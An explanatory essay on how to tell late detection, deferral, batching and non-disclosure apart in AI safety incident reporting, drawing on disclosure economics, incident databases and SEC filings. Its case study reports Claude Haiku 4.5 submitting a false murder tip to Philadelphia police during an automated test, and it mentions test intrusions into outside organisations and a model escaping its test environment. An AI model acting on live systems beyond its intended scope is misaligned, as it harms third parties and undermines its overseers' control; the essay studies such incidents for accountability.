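# Detecting delayed or batched disclosure of AI safety incidents

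## The dates in an incident's history and what counts as delay or batching

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the public interest, or comes close to doing so. The company that developed the system often learns of the event from its own logs. Everyone else learns of it later, when the company or an affected party publishes an account, and sometimes the company publishes several accounts on one day. People then tend to ask whether the company deliberately delayed disclosure, but they can rarely tell from the public dates alone. Those dates look much the same whether the company found its incidents late, found many in a single search of old logs, or found them early and waited.

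### Incidents, near misses and hazards

According to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. Their working definition is an event that caused real-world harm (a harm event) or could have caused it but did not (a near miss). They distinguish incidents from hazards, which are conditions in the system itself, such as a model's tendency to press the submit button on web forms. A hazard can exist in a model for months without consequence, but an incident happens or starts on a particular day, so it makes sense to ask how long it took to be disclosed.

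In October 2026, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance with a different test. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this test is based on control. An AI agent (a model that takes actions such as browsing or running code) causes a "control incident" when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the developer notices. A "control near-miss" falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

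The two tests classify some events differently. A model escaping its test environment without affecting anything outside it is a control incident under the federal test, but at most a near miss under Wei and Heim's. For studying timing, it seems best to count near misses as incidents. They are probably the easiest events for a developer to keep private, because outsiders are unlikely to ask about an event that harmed nobody.

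### From occurrence to database entry

The occurrence date is the day the incident happened or began. The detection date is the day anyone at the developer first noticed it, whether an engineer reading a transcript or an analyst answering an automated alert. The determination date comes later, when the developer decided it had to report the incident. This date is easy to overlook because it isn't visible outside the company, but the decision can take a long time while staff reconstruct what the model did and lawyers check the definitions of a reportable incident.

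The notification date is the day the developer told an affected party or a regulator. One incident can have several notification dates, which may be far apart. The disclosure date is the day the public learned of the incident. The last date is the day the incident was entered in a database. Wei and Heim describe the AI Incident Database, the best known of these, as a crowdsourced collection whose curators filter public submissions, while the OECD's AI Incident Monitor crawls the web for media reports. In both cases, an incident is usually entered only after somebody has published something about it.

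Each pair of neighbouring dates has a reporting lag between them, and different people control its length.

| Lag | Who controls it | What "late" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | The developer, through its logging and monitoring; sometimes the affected party, if it notices first | The developer was not watching closely enough |
| Detection to determination | The developer alone | The investigation was slow, or staff were reluctant to classify the event |
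| Determination to notification | The developer, within any legal deadline | Affected parties or officials could not act on what the developer knew |
| Notification to disclosure | The developer and anyone it has told | The public stayed ignorant after outsiders knew |
| Disclosure to database entry | The database's curators or software | Researchers' counts run behind events |

The dates usually fall in this order, but not always. An affected party may notice the damage before the developer does, and a developer may publish before it has told every agency, so some lags can be zero or negative. A requirement to report within a set number of days is therefore unclear unless it specifies which date starts the count.

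### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia Police Department. It used PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the department's public site for collecting information on such cases. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and performed them. On the form, the model claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page. NDTV Profit reported that it left the name and contact fields blank.

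The site's email system flagged the message as spam and no investigator saw it. This looks like a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition, because detectives could have spent time on a witness who did not exist.

Whether the false tip was also a control incident depends on what Anthropic had told the model, and the press accounts differ. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report directly. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out form submissions. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, relaying a story from Ars Technica, says Anthropic told the model to fill in forms but stop before the last step. The direct quotation deserves more weight. If it is accurate, the model arguably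 broke no explicit rule, and staff could in good faith have needed some days to decide what kind of event it was.

The later dates come mostly from the police. CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* that Anthropic told the department it discovered the incident on 28 September and stopped the testing process then. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October and met with them the next day, and the public learned of the tip on Friday 9 October. So 72 days passed from occurrence to detection, 9 from detection to notification of the police, and 2 from notification to public disclosure, for a total of 83 days.

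In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. That phrase combines the delay in detection with the delay in reporting. The police waited 81 days to hear about the tip. If the company's account is right, nobody at Anthropic knew of it for 72 of those days, so most of the delay was in detection. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that city officials faulted the company for both the failure to notice and the wait afterwards.

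Anthropic's account, as the press reported it, is mostly about severity and repair, and a reader can accept everything it claimed about the harm and still think the police were right about the timing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this case and the others it published that day had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It ended the test and added a validation step for future ones. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations. The police agreed that the damage was limited, but they credited their own safeguards for that and denied that it made the event less serious.

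How far that is right depends on the lag. The 72-day lag reflects on Anthropic's oversight of a test that was interacting with live websites. Somebody had to read the transcript or build a tool to do it, and apparently nobody did for ten weeks. The police could in principle have caught it too, since the message was in their records all along. They found it only after Anthropic's call, according to the Associated Press (2026).

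The nine days raise a different issue, because by then the company knew something that the police did not. Some of that time may have gone into checking transcripts, looking for similar cases and working out whom to contact. A short warning to the department would have needed little of this work, and a detective who received it might have used those nine days to follow it up. Neither side has given a determination date, so nobody outside can tell how much of the time was spent deciding and how much was spent waiting. The nine days are consistent with an ordinary investigation, but also with the company holding its phone call until a larger report was nearly ready.

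The last two days look more like advance notice than delay, because Anthropic already planned to publish on Friday when it contacted the police on Wednesday. The department released its own statement first, citing "full government transparency and accountability", which shows that a developer loses sole control of the disclosure date once it tells anyone else.

The White House heard later than the police. In a statement carried by NDTV Profit, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, a unit that oversees AI development, said Anthropic had contacted it on 9 October itself. The lag from detection to notification was 9 days for the affected party and 11 for the federal government. An analyst who records a single "notification date" has to choose between the two dates.

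Some of these dates are also better supported than others. The police could check 18 July against the submission in their own records, they took the call on 7 October, and 9 October is public record. Only Anthropic can vouch for 28 September, the day it found out, and any judgement about whether the company held the news back depends on that date. Press reports also introduce errors. UA.News puts the call to the police on 8 October. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* says Anthropic took two weeks to discover the tip, but the dates it gives for the tip and the discovery are 72 days apart. A database built from news coverage could easily repeat either mistake.

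### Four explanations for the same silence

When an incident from July becomes public in October, or never does, there are at least four possible explanations. Late detection means the developer did not know about the incident. Deferral means it knew but held back the report for longer than investigation or repair required. Batching means it released several separate incidents together although it could have reported them one by one. Non-disclosure means it knew and told nobody.

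At first, outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because in each one they have seen no report. The Philadelphia tip was an undetected incident between 18 July and 28 September, and between 28 September and 7 October the company knew about it but had not yet shared it. Nothing visible to the police or the public changed on 28 September. Deferral and non-disclosure are just as hard to tell apart until the deferred report arrives. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* mentions an expert, cited by Reuters, who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain "undetected or undisclosed". He may well be right, but failing to detect an incident is very different from failing to disclose it, and an outsider has little basis for judging which happened.

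It is tempting to measure the time from occurrence to disclosure and call a large number suspicious. That number is a sum:

disclosure − occurrence = (detection − occurrence) + (determination − detection) + (notification − determination) + (disclosure − notification)

For the Philadelphia tip, the total is 83 days, and the known parts are 72, 9 and 2 days, with the 9 covering both middle terms. A developer that noticed a false tip on day 3, fixed the cause within a week and then said nothing until day 83 would have the same total. So would a developer that found the tip on day 40 and needed six weeks to establish what the model had done. The first would have deferred its report for more than two months, while the second might not have deferred it at all. No statistical analysis of the total can distinguish these cases, because adding the lags together discards their individual lengths.

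Batching is a property of a group of incidents, so one incident's lag cannot show it. It depends on how far apart the incidents were detected. Suppose a company finds one incident on 1 March and an unrelated one on 1 April, and publishes both on 5 April. If it had finished investigating the first by mid-March, it held that report back and chose to release the two together. If it had instead found both on 1 April, it would have held nothing back, although the public would see the same joint announcement.

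A retrospective review produces this second pattern because it searches old logs and finds several past incidents at the same time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one such review of test transcripts, which found intrusions into three organisations. The October report that included the Philadelphia tip covered four categories of behaviour, with some events going back to May. The White House said the incidents it heard about were discovered in late September. A single search that found all of them would be enough to explain why they appeared together, but their joint appearance would need further explanation if staff had known of some since the summer.

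A company that publishes on a schedule will group the incidents that have accumulated since its last publication, even if nobody decides to hide anything. Anthropic, for example, releases a system card (a document on a model's behaviour and safety tests) with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. Grouping incidents this way still counts as batching if they could have been reported separately. Anthropic does seem to be moving away from this practice. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company plans to publish new cases as they emerge.

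To judge from dates and counts whether a developer reported an incident late, an analyst needs to know when the developer detected it, from a date that someone else can check, and have some idea of how long the investigation and repair needed. To judge whether the developer chose to release separate incidents together, the analyst needs the detection date of every incident in the release and evidence that at least one was ready to be released sooner.

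## Why a developer might wait or group its disclosures

Outsiders could more easily interpret the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false Philadelphia tip and its call to the police if they knew what the company stood to gain or lose by waiting. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar question about when managers withhold bad news from shareholders and what leads them to disclose it. Most of their evidence comes from stock markets, where announcements are numerous and prices react within a day or so. AI incidents are few and some developers have no traded shares, so this research is more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting how often it will occur.

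### When silence pays

Suppose everyone knows that each firm in a group has learned something about its own value. The firms can stay silent but cannot lie. The firm with the best news publishes it. Investors then value each silent firm at the average of those remaining, so the one with the best news among them publishes too. This continues until only the firm with the worst news has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked reliably, there would be little need for disclosure laws.

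Managers are often reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, even when doing so would change only the share price and not the firm's future earnings. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why. Its model drops the assumption that everyone knows the manager has news, so investors can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news. Outsiders likewise can't tell whether a silent AI developer is withholding an incident or has none to report.

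A simple example shows how much such a firm can hide. Let x be the firm's true value, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For an AI developer, a low x would stand for a serious incident. Let p be the probability that the manager has learned x. An informed manager publishes x if it is above a threshold t and otherwise stays silent.

The silent firms are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all firms know nothing, and their average value is 1/2. A share pt know their value and are hiding it, and their average value is t/2. Investors therefore value a silent firm at

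[(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A manager whose news is exactly at the threshold gains nothing by publishing or by hiding it, so this expression must equal t. Rearranging gives

p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability p that the firm is informed | Threshold t (also the share of informed firms that stay silent) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
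|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As investors become more confident that a firm knows something, they more often attribute its silence to bad news, so the firm gains less by hiding it. When the probability that a firm is informed (p) is 0.5, an informed firm hides the worst 41% of possible values, but when p is 0.9 it hides only the worst 24%. A silent firm is also more likely to be hiding something when p is higher, because fewer firms are silent for lack of information. The share of all firms that are hiding something hardly changes (21% and 22%), because the increase in informed firms offsets the smaller range of values each one hides.

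For an AI developer, p depends on what outsiders believe about its monitoring. A developer known for incomplete logs can keep quiet about a serious incident more easily than one known to read every transcript. This gives developers an incentive to keep outsiders uncertain about how good their monitoring is.

The example assumes that publishing costs nothing, which is often wrong for incident reports because they can drive away customers or invite lawsuits. Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it could alter the firm's future earnings, and thinks the reluctance to publish such information is easier to explain. If publishing costs the firm 0.1, it publishes only when x − 0.1 is at least the average value of the silent firms, even if everyone knows it is informed. This puts the threshold at 0.2, so better monitoring would not make all withholding unprofitable. The example also leaves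 out penalties for concealment, which encourage disclosure.

### Bad news from elsewhere

Models like Dye's explain which news a firm hides, but *Not Only What But also When*, a later theoretical paper, points out that they leave no role for the timing of disclosure. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) include timing in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*. In their model, investors don't know whether or when a firm became informed, and outside news relevant to the firm's value arrives later. They found that bad outside news can make firms publish immediately, while good outside news slows them down.

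The earlier example gives a rough idea of why. With p at 0.5, informed firms with values above 0.41 have already published. Bad news about the industry now convinces investors that values lie between 0 and 0.8. The threshold falls in proportion, to about 0.33, and firms hiding values between 0.33 and 0.41 publish at once, because investors now suspect something worse than the truth. Good news that convinced investors that values lie between 0.2 and 1 would instead raise the threshold to about 0.53. Every informed firm that is still silent has a value below 0.41, so none of them would publish. (This sketch ignores a firm's incentive to wait and see what the outside news will be.)

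The asymmetry appears only if firms could have published before the outside news arrived, a condition that Acharya and colleagues call surprising. If they could not, about 59% of informed firms in the example would publish after either kind of news.

The model fits a pattern that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the paper describes, in which earnings warnings within an industry cluster and come faster in poor market conditions, while good news does not cluster. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) gives the 2008 stock market crash as an example of a shock that typically brings a flood of reports of individual firms' troubles.

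*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests a way to recognise withholding. If investors learn of bad news from another source, and managers then disclose information showing that things are less bad than feared, the managers had probably been withholding it.

For AI, this predicts that when one developer's incident becomes public, others will disclose milder incidents of their own within days or weeks. The same sequence can also arise innocently, because a responsible developer that reads about a rival's incident will search its own logs for something similar and may find it. That developer detected its incident only after the rival's became public, whereas a developer that was waiting to disclose had already detected its own.

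### Getting it over with

A single developer also has a reason to disclose several incidents together. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), the economist Richard Thaler argued that losses hurt less when they come together, because each additional loss hurts less than the one before. For example, if displeasure equals the square root of a loss, three losses of size 1 cause 3 units of displeasure when they arrive separately, but only √3, or about 1.7, when they arrive together.

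Psychology alone should not make a communications director too sure that grouping bad news makes it less painful. When Thaler and Eric Johnson asked people about pairs of losses, respondents tended to think that two on the same day were worse than two spread over a week or more.

Readers may also see a pattern in three incidents reported together that they might have attributed to bad luck if each had been reported separately. Grouping probably appeals to developers for a simpler, practical reason, since one announcement means one round of questions from journalists.

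### Evidence that managers hold bad news back

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used stock prices to test whether managers delay bad news. They reasoned that if managers let bad news accumulate and release it all at once, but leak good news early, investors will already know much of the good news when it is formally announced. Prices should then fall further on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. They found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

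The test is indirect, because the researchers could not see when managers learned anything. The asymmetry might instead arise because investors react more strongly to bad news. NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a review of the study, says the study used dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and ruled out four competing explanations. The asymmetry also shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that stopped companies from giving information to selected investors first. This supports the study's explanation, although it seems to be better evidence that managers leaked good news than that they withheld bad news.

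A decade later, Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, still described the evidence as conflicting. They estimated managers' private bad news from residual short interest, the share of bets against a company's stock that other factors don't explain. Companies with higher residual short interest disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and in their filings on significant events. This tendency was weaker where litigation risk was higher, and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price.

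This method is closer to what an analyst of AI incidents would want, because it uses an outside signal of what the company knew. It's still a proxy, and short sellers can be wrong. But the litigation result suggests that a developer's willingness to withhold information depends on the consequences it expects if someone finds out.

### Evidence on Fridays and busy news days

Companies that can't avoid publishing bad news may still choose the day. *Don't File on Friday* (Simmons, 2014) mentions a website with a regular "Friday Night Dump" feature that searches end-of-week company filings for embarrassing news.

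DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, tested whether investors pay less attention on Fridays by comparing 8,166 Friday earnings announcements with 135,417 on other weekdays, from 1995 to mid-2006. The immediate price response to Friday announcements was 15% smaller and the delayed response was 70% larger, as if investors caught up later. Trading volume was 8% lower. An earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2005), reported that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to contain a negative surprise.

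DellaVigna and Pollet checked the dates of 2,487 announcements against newswires. Before 1995, many dates were wrong by at least one trading day, and errors were more common for Friday announcements. They dropped those years because a one-day error puts an announcement in the wrong group. AI disclosure dates taken from press coverage may have similar errors.

The attention result has not held up well. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, also found weaker responses on Fridays, across five types of announcement, but traced them to the kind of company that announces on Fridays. According to Vedrashko's (2016) summary, also titled *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, companies that had ever announced on a Friday got a weaker response than companies that never had, even on Mondays to Thursdays. Among the Friday announcers, responses were no different on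 Fridays than on other days. DellaVigna and Pollet had controlled for company size and some other characteristics, but acknowledged that they could not fully control for differences between companies.

Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, report that after this correction the US effect remains only for earnings announcements, so the original finding may be partly right. They did not find that investors were less attentive on Fridays in Australia, where listed companies have a continuing duty to disclose.

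deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2014), in *Market (In) Attention and The Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found more bad news on Fridays than expected but no drop in attention, so managers may be relying on a tactic that doesn't work. Attention was lower after trading hours and, according to IR Magazine's *Friday* (2014), on days when many other firms were reporting. In a companion paper, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely and colleagues found that the worst earnings news came on Friday evenings. This was the only slot with robust evidence of opportunism, including insider trading in the direction of the news.

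Investors are not the main audience for most AI incidents, so research on safety warnings may be more relevant. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of drug-safety alerts, which found that social media users shared Friday alerts 34% less and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. But health regulators issue these alerts, so the study is evidence about public attention, not companies' choices. Friday alerts might also draw less attention because they concern less important drugs. The Philadelphia tip became public on a Friday, but about one in five announcements would too if companies picked weekdays at random.

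The closest parallel to AI incidents is probably the data breach, which a company often discovers privately and would rather not discuss. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, asked whether US companies announced breaches on days when the press was busy with other news. FIU Business Now (2023) reports that the researchers studied more than 2,700 breaches between 2008 and 2018, and measured how busy each day was by counting unrelated items in a front-page news column of the Wall Street Journal. They used only the predictable part of this measure, since a company can't time an announcement around news it doesn't expect.

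When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The effect was stronger for breaches that were severe, had internal causes, or exposed healthcare data or login credentials. The median loss in market value was $347 million on a day with average news pressure and $85 million when pressure was one standard deviation above average.

The shift in timing is small, even though the incentive looks large. With fewer than one breach a day in the sample, 4.44% amounts to perhaps three or four extra announcements per hundred busy days. Researchers needed thousands of breaches to detect this effect, and nobody could detect one that small in a single AI developer's handful of disclosures. The gap in losses could also partly reflect differences between companies that announce on busy days and those that don't, as in the Friday studies. Foerderer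 concluded in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2022) that longer deadlines give companies more room to plan their announcements.

### Legitimate reasons to wait or group

A developer may also wait for reasons its critics would accept if they knew them. The most common is probably an unfinished investigation. An engineer who finds a strange action in a log may not know whether it reached a real system, how often it happened or whom it affected. A hasty report can name the wrong organisation or understate the damage, and corrections rarely reach as many people as the first version. As with the Philadelphia tip, this is a better reason to delay a full account than to delay a short warning.

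A developer also has good reason to wait when a flaw has not been repaired. A report that explains how a model escaped its test environment may help someone exploit the same weakness elsewhere. Security researchers have long handled this problem by telling a product's maker privately and giving it time to make repairs, often 90 days, before they publish. The reason to wait ends when the repair is complete, or earlier if attackers already know about the flaw. For AI models, it can be hard to say when a repair is complete, because further training may reduce an unwanted behaviour without ever eliminating it. But the developer can usually switch off the affected tool or test much sooner, which may remove most of the danger in publishing.

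Sometimes other people ask the developer to wait. An organisation whose systems a model entered may want to change its passwords and warn its customers before its name appears in the news, and police may not want to alert a suspect. Such a request has a date, and the person who made it can confirm it. The request can't explain a long delay before the developer told that person about the incident. There is no sign that the Philadelphia police made such a request.

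Finally, a developer may group incidents because they share a cause. If a misconfigured test let a model reach three outside systems, staff investigating the first intrusion may find the other two within days, and one report will explain all three better than three partial ones. If the other intrusions turn up months later, the common cause doesn't excuse holding back the first report, since the developer could have disclosed the first intrusion and said that it was still searching for others.

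These reasons can coexist with the strategic ones. A developer might need two weeks to investigate an incident and then wait another month for a convenient moment. If asked about the delay, it could truthfully mention the investigation. The table shows what each motive or reason predicts if it is the main one. Later sections turn some of these predictions into statistical tests.

| Motive or reason | What it predicts in the dates | What else could produce the same dates |
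|---|---|---|
| Hiding the worst news | Longer lags from detection to disclosure for more serious incidents; some become public only when an outsider finds them | Serious incidents take longer to investigate |
| Publishing once outside news is bad | Several developers disclose soon after another's incident, although they detected their own before it | None if the detection dates are reliable; otherwise, searches prompted by the first incident |
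| Combining losses | Detection dates are spread out but the disclosure date is shared; the incidents detected first wait longest | A fixed publication schedule |
| Avoiding attention | Disclosures fall on predictably busy news days or Friday evenings, especially for serious incidents | Chance, or an investigation that happened to end then |
| Unfinished investigation | Disclosure soon after the investigation ends; longer lags for more complicated incidents | A developer that prolongs its investigation in order to wait |
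| Unrepaired flaw | Disclosure soon after the repair; affected parties hear earlier | A repair given low priority because it postpones publication |
| Request from a victim or police | A delay between notification and disclosure that starts with a dated request and ends when it lapses | A developer that encouraged the request |
| One cause behind several incidents | Detection dates close together, a shared repair date and a shared disclosure date | A retrospective review that finds unrelated incidents |

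## What public incident databases record and leave out

Researchers who compare disclosure delays across many incidents usually start with a public database, because they can't ask every developer when its staff noticed each incident. These databases draw mostly on news stories, so their entries show roughly when the public learned of an incident but give little indication of when the developer did.

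### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository have similar submission procedures. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each to learn how the process works. Submission is voluntary and open to anyone, and editors review each submission before publishing it. AIID accepts alleged harms and near harms. AIAAIC also accepts controversies, but it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so an event that a developer has kept private does not qualify.

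The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) checks mainstream media around the world every day, according to an OECD conference presentation (2026). Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put AIM's intake in 2025 at about 330 incident reports a month. AIM's software groups articles about the same event and labels the event an incident, a hazard or "complementary information", such as a government's response to an earlier incident. Each label comes with an AI-written note giving the reason for it. In one entry, about students who cheated in exams with smart glasses, the reason given was that the harm was real because the cheating had already led to invalidated exams.

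| Database | How events arrive | Date on the entry | Several reports of one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions that editors review | Incident date | Editors attach them to one entry |
| AIAAIC | Submissions that editors review | Occurrence date, often only a month or year | Editors link them from one entry |
| AIM | Software that searches the news daily | Publication date of the news report | Software groups the articles |

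The date column follows *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged all three databases as they stood in September 2026. The paper uses AIID's rule that one harmful event or continuous episode is one incident, and that later lawsuits, investigations and recalls are part of that incident. Removing duplicates left 9,001 incidents since 2016, including 6,129 from AIM.

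### Which lags the dates allow

When Agarwal and Nene compared the fields of AIID and AIAAIC in May 2024, the only event date in either database was the date the incident occurred. Neither had a field for when the developer detected the incident, decided to report it or notified anyone. The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't draw on any such field either.

An analyst can estimate the lag from occurrence to disclosure for an AIID entry by subtracting the incident date from the date of the earliest attached article. The same calculation for AIAAIC can be wrong by months when the entry gives only a year. AIM's date is close to the disclosure date, so the analyst has to look for the occurrence date in the articles. AIID also releases weekly snapshots of its data, so the analyst can estimate the lag from disclosure to database entry by comparing snapshots to find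 the week an entry first appeared.

None of the three lets an analyst compute the lag from detection to disclosure. If an editor entered the false Philadelphia tip in AIID, the entry would presumably have 18 July as its incident date and articles from 9 October onwards. An analyst could calculate the 83 days between those dates, but not how many of them passed before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic says it found the tip on 28 September, and that date would appear only if the editor mentioned it in the description.

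Even the recorded occurrence date can be much later than the start of the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to find when each harm began from the records and attached articles, and obtained a date for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where they knew both dates, the one in the database was later than the start of the harm by a median of 117 days, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days. These gaps don't measure how long companies take to disclose incidents, because many of the harms continued for months before anyone complained. Also, when an article gave only the year in which a harm began, the researchers dated it to 1 January, which makes the gap look longer than it was.

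### What gets lost between the harm and the entry

Counts of entries have problems of their own. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. In symbols:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share reported

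Suppose a database lists 10 incidents for a developer in one year and 30 in the next. If use of the developer's models doubled and journalists became 50% more likely to report a failure, the count would triple (2 × 1.5 = 3) with no change in the models' safety.

Several steps determine which incidents are reported. First, somebody has to notice the harm, which is more likely for a car crash than for a slow decline in the quality of online information. Mengesha and colleagues accordingly find that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few gradual or widespread ones. Then somebody has to make the event public. When an incident happens inside a developer's own test environment, often only the developer can decide whether to disclose it.

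For an event to enter AIID, a journalist has to cover it, preferably in English, and someone has to submit it. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the most common sources of AIID's reports in 2024. Agarwal and Nene found that the seven most active accounts, one of them a label for anonymous submissions, had supplied more than 70% of AIID's incidents. One person had supplied 23%, so that person's interests and time off could affect the count.

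Events that get through all these steps may still be hard to use. Studies that keep only incidents exclude AIM entries labelled as hazards. An entry is also useful for studying a company's conduct only if it identifies the company. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) report in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* that 398 of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 named only private individuals or generic actors such as "scammers". Another 400 named organisations that the researchers could not identify with enough confidence.

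Entries also vary widely in how many incidents they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and twelve for 2025. Counting entries suggests a sixfold increase, but three of the 2025 entries were composites based on material such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The researchers estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The increase from 2 to at least 10,000 mostly reflects what someone chose to publish in 2025.

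Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of levels, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. This is good advice for studying harm, but it helps much less with disclosure, because the tendency to report is then the subject of study and is likely to change after a scandal or a new law.

### Batches that the databases create

An analyst who plots AIID or AIM entries over time will see clusters, and some of them have nothing to do with developers.

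If editors clear a three-week backlog of submissions in an afternoon, thirty unrelated incidents can have the same entry date. Editors also add old cases when they come across them. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID's counts for past years keep changing. A count for a recent month is therefore always provisional.

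After one widely read story about a chatbot and a teenager, reporters look for similar cases, and some they find are a year old. AIM uses the date of publication, so it dates them all within the same few weeks. The AI Incident Database (2026) sorted its entries for February to April 2026 by theme and listed eleven under synthetic sexual abuse and related harassment. A reader can't tell from that number alone whether such abuse increased or whether reporters or editors paid more attention to it.

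A single article can also cover many events. When Anthropic described several kinds of unintended model behaviour in one report in October, an editor could reasonably have made one entry or several. A single entry would hide the fact that several behaviours were disclosed together, while separate entries would show it but have the same articles attached to each. The same choice arises when software groups similar articles, and Allmendinger and colleagues had to instruct their language model to separate round-up pieces from reports of particular events.

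Rounding dates produces the most artificial clusters. Allmendinger and colleagues assign incidents dated only by year to 1 January, and they caution that this makes their first-quarter counts too high. Testing such data for batches would produce a false positive every 1 January.

Analysts can address all four problems by using the database only to find incidents. They then look up when the developer or the affected party first made each one public, and count several incidents as a batch only if those dates coincide.

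### Incidents in securities filings

Two studies from 2026 compare the databases with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of significant events. They must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The filings have exact dates and false statements in them carry legal liability, so they may show whether and when a company acknowledged an incident.

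In a peer-reviewed study, Chincholikar and Chawla started from the 1,389 AIID incidents already mentioned. They excluded those involving private companies, foreign companies and unidentifiable actors, which left 307 incidents at 21 listed companies, more than half of them at Alphabet or Meta. For each incident, they searched the company's filings over the following 12 months. Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing as identifiable events, and another 3 appeared only through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit. For 278, the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosure.

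The few incidents disclosed to investors tended to involve money or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported losses of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to its robotaxi company, Cruise. Severity made no detectable difference to whether an incident was disclosed, but seven disclosures are too few to detect one reliably.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined the broader question of whether companies had warned investors about this type of risk at all. In a preprint, they used language models to sort incidents and the risk sections of filings into the same 24 risk types, and checked the models' work against a human coder. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with filings both before and after the event. In 44.5% of these cases, the company disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident. In 5.2% it did so only afterwards, and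 in 50% at neither time. In the remaining seven cases, it did so only beforehand. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

One study finds almost no disclosure and the other finds it for half the incidents, mostly because they differ in what they count as disclosure. In the broader study, a sentence in Microsoft's filings saying that AI algorithms "may be flawed" is enough for a match. When Allmendinger and colleagues counted only incidents that the company itself had reported, they found 33 of 1,901, or 1.7%, close to the 1.3% in the smaller study.

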